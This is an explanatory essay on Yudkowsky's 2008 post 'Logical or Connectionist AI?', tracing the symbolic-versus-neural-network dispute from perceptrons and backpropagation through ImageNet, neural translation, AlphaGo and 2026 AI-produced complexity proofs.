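# Yudkowsky's "Logical or Connectionist AI?" (2008) and the dispute between symbolic AI and neural networks

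## Symbolic AI and neural networks before 2008

On 17 November 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, published "Logical or Connectionist AI?" on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that logical and connectionist AI are only two of many designs, and that the failures of one do not show that the other will work.

Logical AI, more often called symbolic AI or "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI), builds programs out of explicit symbols and rules that people write. In the standard example, a programmer stores a fact, human(Socrates), and a rule, human(x) → mortal(x), meaning that whatever is human is mortal. The program finds a rule whose left side matches a stored fact, substitutes Socrates for x, and adds mortal(Socrates) to its store. This procedure uses only the form of the expressions, not any knowledge of who Socrates was,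 and its conclusion is true whenever the premises are true.

An expert system applies the same idea to a specialist field. One rule for a car mechanic might be: IF the starter turns the engine AND the tank holds fuel AND the engine does not start, THEN test the ignition. Minsky (1990) writes in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* that a few hundred such rules could drive a successful commercial product. Rules were appealing because a programmer could fix a failure by adding another one. This usually worked at first, but as the rules accumulated, each new one became more likely to interact with the others in unforeseen ways. When no IF part fitted the case exactly, the program also needed a way to decide which rule was "closest", which the rules themselves did not supply. Olazaran (1991) recounts in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that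 expert systems nonetheless became symbolic AI's main commercial success in the early 1980s, helped by government money that followed Japan's 1981 announcement of a ten-year, $850 million computing project.

Connectionism is the attempt to produce intelligence with networks of simple connected units that learn from examples. The programmer supplies inputs with the right answers rather than writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts numbers inside the network until its answers improve.

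### The perceptron and XOR

The first famous machine of this kind was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957. In its simplest form it takes inputs x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b, and gives the output

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b > 0, and y = 0 otherwise.

An input with a positive weight counts as evidence for the answer 1, and one with a negative weight counts against it. To learn, the machine compares its output y with the correct answer t. It then adds η(t − y)xᵢ to each weight and η(t − y) to b, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the change. When the answer is correct, t − y is zero, so the weights and b stay the same.

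Suppose the weights are 0.4 and −0.2, b is −0.1 and η is 0.5. For the input (1, 0), the correct output is 0. The sum is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is above zero, so the machine wrongly outputs 1. Since t − y = −1, the first weight falls by 0.5 to −0.1 and b falls by 0.5 to −0.6. The second weight doesn't change because its input was 0. For the same input, the sum is now −0.7, so the machine correctly outputs 0.

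Rosenblatt proved that this procedure makes only a bounded number of errors if some setting of the weights solves the task. His Mark I machine had 400 photocells for input and a middle layer of units between them and the output. Yuxi Liu explains in *Backstory of Backpropagation* that Rosenblatt usually wired the middle layer at random and kept it fixed, so only the last layer learned.

The proviso in the theorem matters a great deal. Take XOR, "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A perceptron that computed it would have to satisfy four conditions:

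- for (0, 0), answer 0: b ≤ 0
- for (1, 0), answer 1: w₁ + b > 0
- for (0, 1), answer 1: w₂ + b > 0
- for (1, 1), answer 0: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b ≤ 0, the right-hand side is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b is positive. That contradicts the last condition, so no such weights exist. Geometrically, a perceptron with two inputs divides the plane with a straight line, and no straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the other two corners of the square.

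Stacking more layers does not help if each layer only multiplies and adds. If the first layer turns x into Ax + a and the second turns that into B(Ax + a) + c, the result is (BA)x + (Ba + c), which a single layer could compute. The middle units must be nonlinear. For example, let h₁ be 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, meaning at least one input is 1, and let h₂ be 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, meaning both are. The output unit then outputs 1 when h₁ − h₂ > 0.5, which happens when exactly one input is 1.

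| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers knew early that a single-layer network could not compute every logical function. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins, which Olazaran quotes, used XOR as an example and noted that the share of logical functions a single layer can compute shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Hawkins also knew that several layers could compute any logical function, but nobody had a way to train them.

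### Backpropagation

Rosenblatt's rule needs a correct answer for every unit it adjusts. The experimenter can supply one for the output, but not for the units in the middle. In 1962 Rosenblatt tried to create error signals for the middle units using rules of thumb. He called this the "back-propagating error-correction procedure". Liu calls the results hacky. The first layer had to learn much more slowly than the second, or the system became unstable.

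The modern method replaces the all-or-nothing unit with a smooth S-shaped function such as σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With a hard threshold, a slight change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, which doesn't show whether the weight moved in the right direction. The smooth function makes every small change in a weight produce a small change in the error, and backpropagation computes the size of that change using the chain rule of calculus.

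The smallest case has one input x, one middle unit h = σ(ux) and one output y = σ(vh), with the error E = ½(y − t)². The chain rule gives

∂E/∂v = (y − t) · y(1 − y) · h

∂E/∂u = (y − t) · y(1 − y) · v · h(1 − h) · x

The first two factors are the same in both lines. The algorithm computes them once, at the output, and reuses them as it moves back towards the input, so one backward sweep gives the derivatives for every weight, however many layers there are. Each weight then takes a small step downhill, changing by −η times its own derivative. With x = 1, t = 1, u = 0 and v = 1, the output starts at 0.622, and the derivatives are about −0.044 for v and −0.022 for u. A step with η = 1 raises both weights by those amounts, and the output increases to 0.629. Training repeats this many times. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, noted that a well-known demonstration network took 2,232 repetitions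 of its training cycle to learn XOR, and wondered whether to be more impressed that it learned or that it learned so laboriously.

Credit for inventing backpropagation depends on what counts as invention. Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis set out the mathematical core of the method, but it was written in Finnish and had no effect on neural network research. Paul Werbos's doctoral thesis followed in 1974, the date given for backpropagation in the university course notes *Historical Context and Timeline*. Liu dates Werbos's discovery to 1971 and reports that he struggled to publish it until about 1982. David Rumelhart independently rediscovered the method in 1982. It became widely known through a 1986 paper in *Nature* by Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* groups this paper with the two volumes on "parallel distributed processing" that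 drove the connectionist revival that year.

It is odd that the first generation missed the method, since control engineers were using close relatives of it in the 1950s. Liu is puzzled too, and considers bad luck the most likely explanation. The next most likely, in Liu's view, is that everyone assumed real neurons either fire or do not, which made a unit with smooth output seem biologically unrealistic.

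### The 1969 book

Researchers already knew that a perceptron could not compute XOR when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969, as Hawkins's review shows, although popular histories say the book killed neural network research by proving it. The book's introduction presents a result about a harder task, telling whether a drawn figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert considered perceptrons that add up evidence from many small detectors, each covering only a patch of limited width. They then drew four long figures that differ only at their two ends. The first is in separate pieces. Altering either end joins them, but altering both leaves the figure in pieces again. No detector covers both ends, so the evidence from the two alterations adds up. If each alone pushes the total over the threshold, both together push it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies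 the fourth figure as connected. The proof has the same form as the one for XOR, with the two ends of the figure as the two inputs.

The theorems in *Perceptrons* covered machines with a single trained layer. For machines with many layers, the book gave "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and described confirming or rejecting that judgement as an important research problem.

Many of the people who might have taken up the problem had already moved to other work. Olazaran, a sociologist of science who interviewed many of the participants, found that two of the three main American groups stopped working on neural networks around 1965 or 1966. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford repeatedly failed to train more than one layer and moved to adaptive filters for antennas and telephone lines, where the same mathematics worked very well. The team at the Stanford Research Institute,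 which was running out of money, hired a student of Minsky's to teach them LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI, and turned to building a robot. Rosenblatt carried on until his death in a boating accident in 1971, but a former official of the Office of Naval Research, his main funder, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. Olazaran therefore calls the book a last push to a field already in decline.

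This does not fully clear Minsky and Papert of blame. Minsky had been making the same arguments since the late 1950s, in public quarrels with Rosenblatt, and he had been a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute team. Some of the damage people blame on *Perceptrons* may have come from the campaign that preceded it.

Olazaran goes further and denies that the critics had the better technical case. He argues that the limits of one-layer machines did not oblige anyone to abandon machines with several layers, and that people took the book as a verdict on the whole field because symbolic AI had the institutions, the computers and the backing of the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA. In a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, he again traced the "official" reading of the debate to symbolic AI's need for legitimacy. He is surely right that the theorems did not justify a verdict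 on the whole field, but his own interviews fit poorly with his explanation of why people left. Widrow said he stopped because he had not succeeded in training several layers, and Charles Rosen, who led the Stanford Research Institute team, called that problem the most critical one. Yuxi Liu also emphasizes technical trouble, arguing that connectionism died in the 1960s because its networks could not be scaled up and revived once backpropagation made that possible. Most connectionist researchers had left before the book could have influenced their decision.

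In 1988 Papert retold the affair as the story of Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill her. He conceded that there was "some hostility" behind the work and that they had resented the money going to neural networks. But he insisted that more than half of the book consisted of findings in the perceptron's favour. He said that people in AI wanted universal mechanisms, and so treated a study of particular tasks as proof that neural networks were bad at everything. He was writing after the revival, when he had reason to play down the book's criticism. Still, he made the useful observation that the celebrated new networks ran on small computers and that people could easily have run them in 1970. If so, slow hardware cannot explain why those particular demonstrations came so late, and the missing training method looks like the better explanation. Papert, however, attributed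 the revival to changes in intellectual fashion, and he warned that nobody had shown that success on toy problems would carry over to problems of realistic size.

### Minsky's case for combining the two

By 1990 both approaches had working products and vocal advocates. Minsky told both camps that they were wrong, and wrote that asking which approach was best was "simply a wrong question". Symbolic programs could plan, parse sentences and search through alternatives, but they failed on exceptions and on knowledge that was only roughly true. Neural networks could recognise even noisy or incomplete patterns, but a trained network could do only what it had learned, and it had no good way to hold one part of a problem in memory while working on another.

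Minsky proposed building systems out of diverse parts, some connectionist and some symbolic, with further machinery to manage them and switch methods when one got stuck. He based this on a view of the brain as thousands of specialised subsystems that evolution had piled together, whereas researchers on both sides wanted to explain intelligence from a few principles, as physics explains matter. If he was right, no single mechanism would be enough. The essay is much stronger on what each approach lacked than on how to join them. Minsky described the managing machinery mostly by referring to conjectures in his earlier book, *The Society of Mind*, and reported no working system that had it.

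By 2008, neural networks were one respectable method of classification among several, and they typically had a single hidden layer. *Machine Learning's Arc Of History* credits George Cybenko with the theorem that such a network can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. But the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. From the 1990s, neural networks had a strong rival in the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples by the boundary with the widest margin. Unlike backpropagation, its training cannot get stuck in a second-best solution. In 2012, an image-recognition result changed the standing of neural networks.

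## What the 2008 post argues, and whether the argument holds

"Logical or Connectionist AI?" belongs to a series of essays on AI method. The previous essay, "The Nature of Logic", appeared on Overcoming Bias on 15 November 2008. On 12 November, the economist Robin Hanson had started a different discussion on the same blog with "Fund UberTool?", a post about an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working, and soon asked why a self-improving AI should be any more believable. This began the foom debate, in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether one AI could improve itself very fast and overtake the world.

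*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange as a book. Its contents list includes neither of the two essays on logic, and Yudkowsky's first chapter is "The Weak Inside View", from 18 November. The omission makes sense because the post, though it came out five days after the debate began, concerns how people should argue about AI methods rather than how fast AI will improve.

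### What logic is good for

In "The Nature of Logic", Yudkowsky describes a job that suits logic perfectly. A company is designing a chip with a hundred million transistors and wants to be certain that the chip multiplies correctly. Trying every pair of 64-bit numbers would take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ checks. The company can instead describe the transistors in logical statements and derive a proof, perhaps a million steps long, in which each step preserves truth.

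This works because transistors almost never fail. Suppose instead that each step relied on a new premise with a 99.9% chance of being true, a reliability that general statements about people rarely reach. The chance that all the premises were true would be 99% after ten steps, 37% after a thousand, and almost zero after a million.

Yudkowsky's other complaint is that the program that concludes "Socrates is mortal" does very little of the thinking. A person has to pick Socrates out of the scene, decide that he counts as human, enter that fact, read the answer and take the hemlock away from him. The program makes only one small inference, and logic doesn't determine which inferences are worth making.

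These reasons underlie the most sweeping forecast in the later post, that GOFAI would never produce general intelligence, even on a computer as big as the moon. Yudkowsky says there that this opinion follows from his own view of intelligence and not, "even as suggestive evidence", from the failure of a thousand earlier programs. A reader could therefore accept either the forecast or what he says about failures and reject the other.

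### The Lemon Glazing Fallacy

People outside the field often asked Yudkowsky whether he built neural networks or expert systems, in the tone of "Are you a good witch or a bad witch?" He attributed the question to successful marketing by promoters of neural networks, who "left out the math" and sold them as a rebellion of freedom and flexibility against control and rigidity. He saw a neural network as a piece of calculus, a system that reduces its error by adjusting its numbers through gradient descent, and thought this involved deeper mathematics than the syllogism about Socrates. He even considered a neural network more analysable than a logical database, because more of the cognitive work happens inside the computer, where people can examine it.

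Yudkowsky cites no documents for this history and names no researcher who made the sales pitch. But Papert had a similar impression in 1988, when he attributed the connectionist revival to intellectual fashion.

The pitch, as Yudkowsky reports it, was that the failure of logical systems had shown that intelligence isn't logical, so the field needed neural networks. He named this the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, after a template that will support any new idea at all:

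1. All earlier attempts at AI failed to produce true intelligence.
2. None of them had delicious lemon glazing.
3. Therefore an AI with delicious lemon glazing will work.

The failure of one approach sounds like a better argument for another when the speaker presents only two options. If the only choices are logic and neural networks, every failure of one seems to support the other. With thousands of techniques to choose from, nobody would treat the failure of technique 283 as a reason to adopt technique 420 rather than technique 59,832.

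Yudkowsky adds that failures do not even show what a successful system should leave out. A computer with no power cord does not work, but it would be silly to conclude that a good computer must not use an Intel processor or electricity. He applies the same standard to neural networks, which had also been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years. By this he means "not yet succeeding", which he says supports no particular conclusion by itself. He objects instead to people still selling a 30-year-old idea as a revolution.

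The post also includes an aside about safety, which has no bearing on which AI method will work. Yudkowsky says it took seventeen years to get from the perceptron to backpropagation, a step that looks in hindsight like a few hours' work. He concludes that people who expect AI to be 30 years away are foolish to postpone the theory of making it safe, which he called Friendliness theory. One commenter answered that the field now had far more researchers, with better computers and communications. One historical delay doesn't show how long a different problem will take, but Yudkowsky needed only the weaker point that such delays happen.

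### Systems outside the dichotomy

The post's main examples are systems that Yudkowsky says do not belong on a spectrum between logic and neural networks. The best of them is the Bayesian network, which he had introduced in "The Nature of Logic" with a burglar alarm. A logical program with the rule "if the alarm sounds, there is a burglar" has trouble when it is told that there was also an earthquake. It should withdraw its conclusion if the alarm was the only evidence and keep it if the police reported the burglar, but ordinary logic includes no record of how the program reached a conclusion.

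A Bayesian network handles this with probabilities. Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have a 1% chance on any day, independently, and the alarm sounds if and only if at least one of them happens. The probability of an alarm is then 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0199. Once it sounds, the probability of a burglary is 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the earthquake explains the alarm, and the probability of a burglary drops back to 1%.

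Programmers can write such a network by hand or let it learn from data. It can run in parallel without central control, which connectionists promoted as an advantage of their own systems, yet mathematicians can prove its results correct from the axioms of probability.

Yudkowsky's next example is a robot that learned to run in about a minute, controlled by roughly twenty artificial neurons. Its builders had studied biology in detail and given each neuron its own name and equation. They understood exactly how the network worked, and it barely resembled networks trained with backpropagation.

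The last example is the translator Google used before switching to a neural network in 2016. Someone at a conference had told Yudkowsky that it was a triumph for the chaotic side of AI, because nobody on the team spoke Arabic. He replied that this mattered no more than the fact that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, played chess poorly. Peter Norvig of Google told him that the team had started with a real Bayesian calculation and then moved a couple of steps away from it. In the textbook form of that calculation, the program takes an Arabic sentence a and looks for the English sentence e that maximises P(e) × P(a | e). It estimates P(e) from a large amount of English text and P(a | e) from existing translations.

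Yudkowsky scorns people who try to escape the dichotomy with a hybrid system. He pities the "poor souls" who propose one "after mighty strains", and remarks that compromise does not always lead to the best design. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the truth must lie in the middle, but it does not answer Minsky, who argued for combining the two approaches because of what each could and could not do. Yudkowsky's dismissal is also hard to reconcile with his own essay of two days earlier, where he wrote that logic is better at checking steps than at choosing them. If so, the obvious thing to try is a hybrid in which another method proposes the steps and logic checks them.

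### How much a failure proves

Yudkowsky's claim that past failures are not even suggestive evidence is too strong, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose exactly one group of methods contains the method that will eventually produce general intelligence. Before looking at the record, someone gives logic a probability of 0.4, neural networks 0.2 and everything else 0.4. Suppose also that if logic is the right approach, it still had a 0.5 chance of failing so far, because the work is hard and the computers were slow. If logic is the wrong approach, it was certain to fail.

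Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed failure in that case, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For logic this gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, while the others stay at 0.2 and 0.4. Dividing each by their total, 0.8, gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The last row shows the same calculation for the failure of neural networks.

| | Logic | Neural networks | Anything else |
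|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the record | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| After counting logic's failure | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| After counting the networks' failure too | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

Logic's failure is evidence against logic and raises the probability of neural networks, but it raises the probability of every rival in the same proportion. "Anything else" was twice as likely as neural networks beforehand and still is afterwards. Once the networks' own failure is also counted, their probability falls below where it started. If "anything else" is also given a 0.5 chance of having failed so far, all three return to their starting probabilities, because a record of equal failure doesn't favour any of them.

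The calculation also shows why the dichotomy makes the bad argument persuasive. Without the third column, logic starts at 0.67 and neural networks at 0.33. Logic's failure then moves both to 0.5, so all the probability that logic loses goes to neural networks.

The failures of logic count less against it the more likely a workable approach was to have failed anyway. If that chance was 0.95, because no computer of the period was remotely fast enough, the probability assigned to logic falls only from 0.40 to 0.39. Yudkowsky's "not even suggestive" would then be nearly right, but he needed to argue for that assumption and did not. Either way, he is right on his main point, that the failures of logic give no reason to choose neural networks over any other rival.

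### Two points or two regions

One commenter accepted Yudkowsky's technical history but thought he had misread the dichotomy. For many people, the commenter wrote, "neural networks" was shorthand for continuous computation, as opposed to the discrete steps of logic. Symbolic AI also covered a range of methods. By the 1970s, its researchers were exploring logics that can withdraw a conclusion and others that deal with possibility and necessity. The dichotomy was therefore more like a division between two broad groups of methods. It was also cultural, since AI researchers of the time did not learn continuous mathematics and did not want to see it in papers.

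Ashok Goel makes a similar point in a column for the magazine of the AAAI, the field's main American professional society. He thinks the real division is between rationalists, who base intelligence on knowledge, and empiricists, who base it on learning associations from data. He writes that each camp tends to attack a caricature of the other, treating one algorithm, such as backpropagation, as the other side's whole position. Under Goel's division, Google's translator does fit the dichotomy, on the empiricist side, because it learned from data. This makes Yudkowsky's example much weaker.

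The commenter was right that there was a real division between discrete and continuous methods. This division supports the connectionist argument more than a contrast between two individual methods would, because the failure of many discrete methods is some reason to try continuous ones. But Bayesian networks also compute with continuous probabilities, so the argument gives no reason to choose neural networks in particular.

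Another commenter did offer such a reason, writing that neural networks are not lemon glazing because they approximate the human brain, which is known to produce intelligence. The same commenter conceded that backpropagation is far simpler than the workings of a single rat neuron, and Yudkowsky had brought up the twenty-neuron robot to show how little ordinary networks resemble biology. Still, the resemblance is a positive argument, good or bad, that does not depend on the failure of logic. Yudkowsky refuted one poor argument for neural networks but did not show that there were no better ones.

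### Whether a network can see that a figure is connected

A comment signed "Marvin Minsky" accused Yudkowsky of repeating misinformation about *Perceptrons* from people who had not read it. The commenter claimed that even a network with many layers could not determine whether a large picture shows one connected object or several, unless the number of layers was of the order of the number of points in the picture, because "a loop-free network cannot do the needed recursion". The commenter admitted to having no decent proof. The content fits Minsky's published views, but the signature does not establish that he wrote the comment.

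Yudkowsky replied that he had never said backpropagation invalidated the book. He said he would not be surprised if networks failed at the task, because most detect local features and connectedness is a property of the whole figure.

The theorem behind the comment comes from a paper older than the book, Minsky and Papert's *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967). It covers perceptrons whose detectors can take input from points anywhere in the picture, unlike the narrow detectors in the book's four-figure example. Minsky and Papert defined the order of a property as the smallest k for which a perceptron can recognize the property using detectors that each take input from at most k points. They showed that connectedness has no finite order, whereas convexity has an order of at most 3, because a detector can check whether two points are in the figure while the point halfway between them is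 missing.

The proof uses a grid of 2m + 1 rows, each 4m² squares long. Every odd-numbered row is completely black, and the m even-numbered rows can hold any pattern. The figure is connected exactly when every even row contains at least one black square, since an empty row cuts it in two. Suppose a weighted sum of detectors that each see at most k squares could decide whether the figure is connected. The position of a black square within its row doesn't affect the answer, so averaging the sum over all rearrangements of the squares within each even row turns it into a polynomial of degree at most k in x₁, …, xₘ, the numbers of black squares in the even rows.

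Let xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))², where t runs through the whole numbers from 0 to 2m. The total must not pass the threshold when t is odd, because one of the rows is then empty, but it must pass when t is even, because no row is empty. The total therefore crosses the threshold 2m times, so it must be a polynomial in t of degree at least 2m. Its degree is at most 2k, so k must be at least m, which means that no fixed k works for grids of every size.

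This proof covers a single weighted sum. Minsky and Papert stated that connectedness would still need an exponentially growing number of terms in machines with one further layer of threshold units. But the task is easy for a machine that works one step at a time. They showed that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one square of tape at a time, needs little more than 2 log₂ N squares of tape for a picture of N squares, or about 40 squares of tape for a picture of a million squares.

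*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) covers the same kind of problem for the transformer, the layered network behind today's large language models. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with links between some of them, and the task is to decide whether a path connects two given vertices. A picture becomes a graph if each black square is a vertex linked to its black neighbours. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the number of layers a transformer needs for this task grows only with the logarithm of the number of vertices.

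Each round doubles the maximum length of the paths the method can find. At the start, the network marks every pair of vertices that are identical or directly linked. In each round it marks a pair (i, j) if it has already marked (i, k) and (k, j) for some vertex k. After one round it has found every path of up to two links, after two rounds every path of up to four, and after log₂ n rounds every path in a graph of n vertices. Each round takes two layers and the rest of the work takes 18, so a transformer of depth d can handle n vertices if 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ d. It can handle 128 vertices with 32 layers and about 2.1 billion with 80.

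This formula gives 58 layers for a picture with a million black squares, compared with roughly a million according to the comment. The comment was already wrong in 2008. Merrill and Sabharwal cite lecture notes from 2000 for the result that loop-free circuits of threshold units can decide connectivity in logarithmic depth.

Besides its layers, the construction uses n³ blank input positions as working space, which is about two million for 128 vertices and 10¹⁸ for a million. The layer counts for large graphs would therefore be enough, but nobody could run a transformer with that many input positions.

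The comment's claim is better supported for networks of fixed depth. A transformer of fixed depth cannot solve connectivity for graphs of every size, unless two classes of problems that most theorists consider different turn out to be the same. Making the network wider does not help unless the width grows faster than any polynomial. This limit applies to graphs in general, and pictures are a special case that might be easier. The commenter also complained that connectionists keep quiet about what their networks cannot do, but that does not apply to researchers who publish theorems like these.

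Step-by-step reasoning supplies the loop that the commenter thought was missing. When a language model writes out intermediate steps, it reads each one back as input for the next, so the same layers run repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal show that with only logarithmically many steps, a fixed-depth transformer still has the limits it has without them. With no cap on the number of steps, those limits disappear, and *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) cites work showing that a large enough transformer can then, informally, simulate any algorithm.

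As with Cybenko's theorem, the proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may still fail to find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this on a related task, tracking the combined effect of a long series of shuffles of five objects. They trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and measured the longest sequence each could handle with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to what the theory predicted.

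The evidence on connectivity itself is more mixed. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that a transformer with L layers can handle paths of at most 3ᴸ links, and that whether it learns a correct method within that limit depends on the training data. It also cites a 2024 result that leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs, and a 2025 result that transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew.

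## What the rise of deep learning showed

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that neural networks had been "failing" for 30 years and that this fact alone supported no conclusion. Four years later, a neural network won by a wide margin in the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

The organisers supplied about 1.2 million labelled images for training. Each program made five guesses about every test image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto, reports an error rate of 15.3% for their winning network and 26.2% for the runner-up. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winner's error rate as 16.4%, the result without extra training images.

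Their entry was the only one that used deep learning that year, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), and by 2014 nearly every entry used it. The winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015, below a trained person's rate of about 5%, and to 2.25% in 2017.

The Toronto team trained its network with backpropagation. Both that method and the network's basic design, which applies the same small detectors all over the image, dated from the 1980s, but the labelled images from ImageNet were new. Fei-Fei Li, who led the work on ImageNet, spent more than two years on it while colleagues doubted that so many pictures would help. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes an interview in which she recalled, "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data."

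The hardware was new too. Two graphics processors, chips built for video games, trained the network's 60 million weights in five to six days. The network had eight trained layers, and removing any one of the five that scanned the image made the results worse.

Several training tricks made this depth and size workable. With the older S-shaped units, leaving aside the effect of the weights, the backward sweep multiplies the error signal by at most 1/4 at each layer, so seven layers can shrink it more than 16,000-fold. The team instead used max(0, x), which has a slope of 1 whenever the unit is active, and networks with these units learned several times faster.

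To stop the network from memorising its examples, the team trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of each picture. They also switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers at every training step, so that no unit could rely on particular other units.

In a later prologue to their paper, the Toronto researchers explain why backpropagation disappointed people in the 1980s. Deep networks needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation", but many researchers concluded that training them from random starting weights was too difficult. A network of 1980s size would have failed at ImageNet whether or not the approach was sound, so its failure was very weak evidence against the approach.

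Yudkowsky was therefore right about the record of neural networks. But the Toronto team's success does not support the argument he attacked, because that success did not depend on logic having failed.

Whether a failing method improves with more resources is a better guide to its prospects than how long it has been failing. Supporters of any such method can say that it only needs bigger computers, but the Toronto team had evidence for this claim. Its larger and deeper networks did better, and the team predicted further gains from faster processors and bigger datasets. The results of the next five contests supported that prediction.

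### Google's translator

Yudkowsky had cited Google's statistical translator as a system that did not fit on a spectrum from logic to neural networks. Google began replacing it with a neural network in September 2016, starting with Chinese-to-English translation. Le and Schuster (2016) explain in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* that the old system broke a sentence into words and phrases and translated them largely independently. The new one encoded the whole sentence as a list of vectors, then produced the translation one word at a time, giving most weight to the parts of the original relevant to each word.

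Le and Schuster report that the network cut translation errors by 55% to 85% on several major language pairs. These percentages measure how much of the gap in ratings between the old system and human translators the network closed, not how many fewer mistakes it made. Bilingual raters scored translations of isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the network 4.26 and the humans 4.64, so the network closed about 60% of the gap. Le and Schuster acknowledged that the network still dropped words and mangled rare names.

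The replacement weakens Yudkowsky's example. His third kind of system had run a major product for ten years, but a neural network then did the job better. In Goel's terms, Google only swapped one way of learning from data for another.

Yet the neural translator is also a probability model. The old approach combined separate estimates of P(e) and P(a | e), while the network estimates the probability of an English sentence e given the original a directly, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words:

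P(e | a) = P(e₁ | a) × P(e₂ | e₁, a) × P(e₃ | e₁, e₂, a) × …

Yudkowsky was right that "neural" and "probabilistic" are not opposites. But the many AI designs he described turned out to be less separate than he suggested, because a neural network could take over the work of another design.

### AlphaGo

Hybrids did better than the post's mockery would lead anyone to expect. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, joined two neural networks to a search through possible continuations of the game. One network gave each legal move a probability P of being the move a strong player would choose. The other looked at a position and estimated who would win. At each point in the search, the program followed the move with the highest value of

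Q + c · P / (1 + N),

where N is the number of times it has already tried the move, Q is the average result of those tries and c is a constant. This is a slightly simplified form of the rule.

Suppose c is 1, results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3. The program tries A first. If the result is 0.1, A's score becomes 0.1 + 0.6/2 = 0.4, still above B's 0.3, so the program tries A again. If the second result is −0.1, A's average drops to 0 and its score to 0.6/3 = 0.2, so the program tries B next. The program therefore starts with the moves the network rates highly, but can switch to others when the search shows those moves turning out badly.

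Goel calls AlphaGo's search symbolic machinery and complains that the two camps argue over where the program's real power lay, with "much heat but little insight". DeepMind reported that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, it would have had almost no chance against the full program. But programs that searched without such networks had never got beyond amateur strength, so both the search and the networks were necessary.

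Yudkowsky mocked hybrids of networks and *logic*, and AlphaGo doesn't deduce anything, so it isn't strictly the kind of hybrid he mocked. But it does search over explicit rules, which was a central technique of symbolic AI and the one Deep Blue relied on.

### Proof checkers

The mathematical results of 2026 involve logic in the strict sense. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent of a matrix, whose formulas differ only in their signs. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both have n! terms for an n × n matrix, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in about n³ steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

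According to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp((log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, up to a constant in the exponent, and OpenAI's proof gives the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since (log n)^(4/3) is log n times (log n)^(1/3), Anthropic's bound equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). That exponent grows without limit, so the number of operations eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, even n¹⁰⁰.

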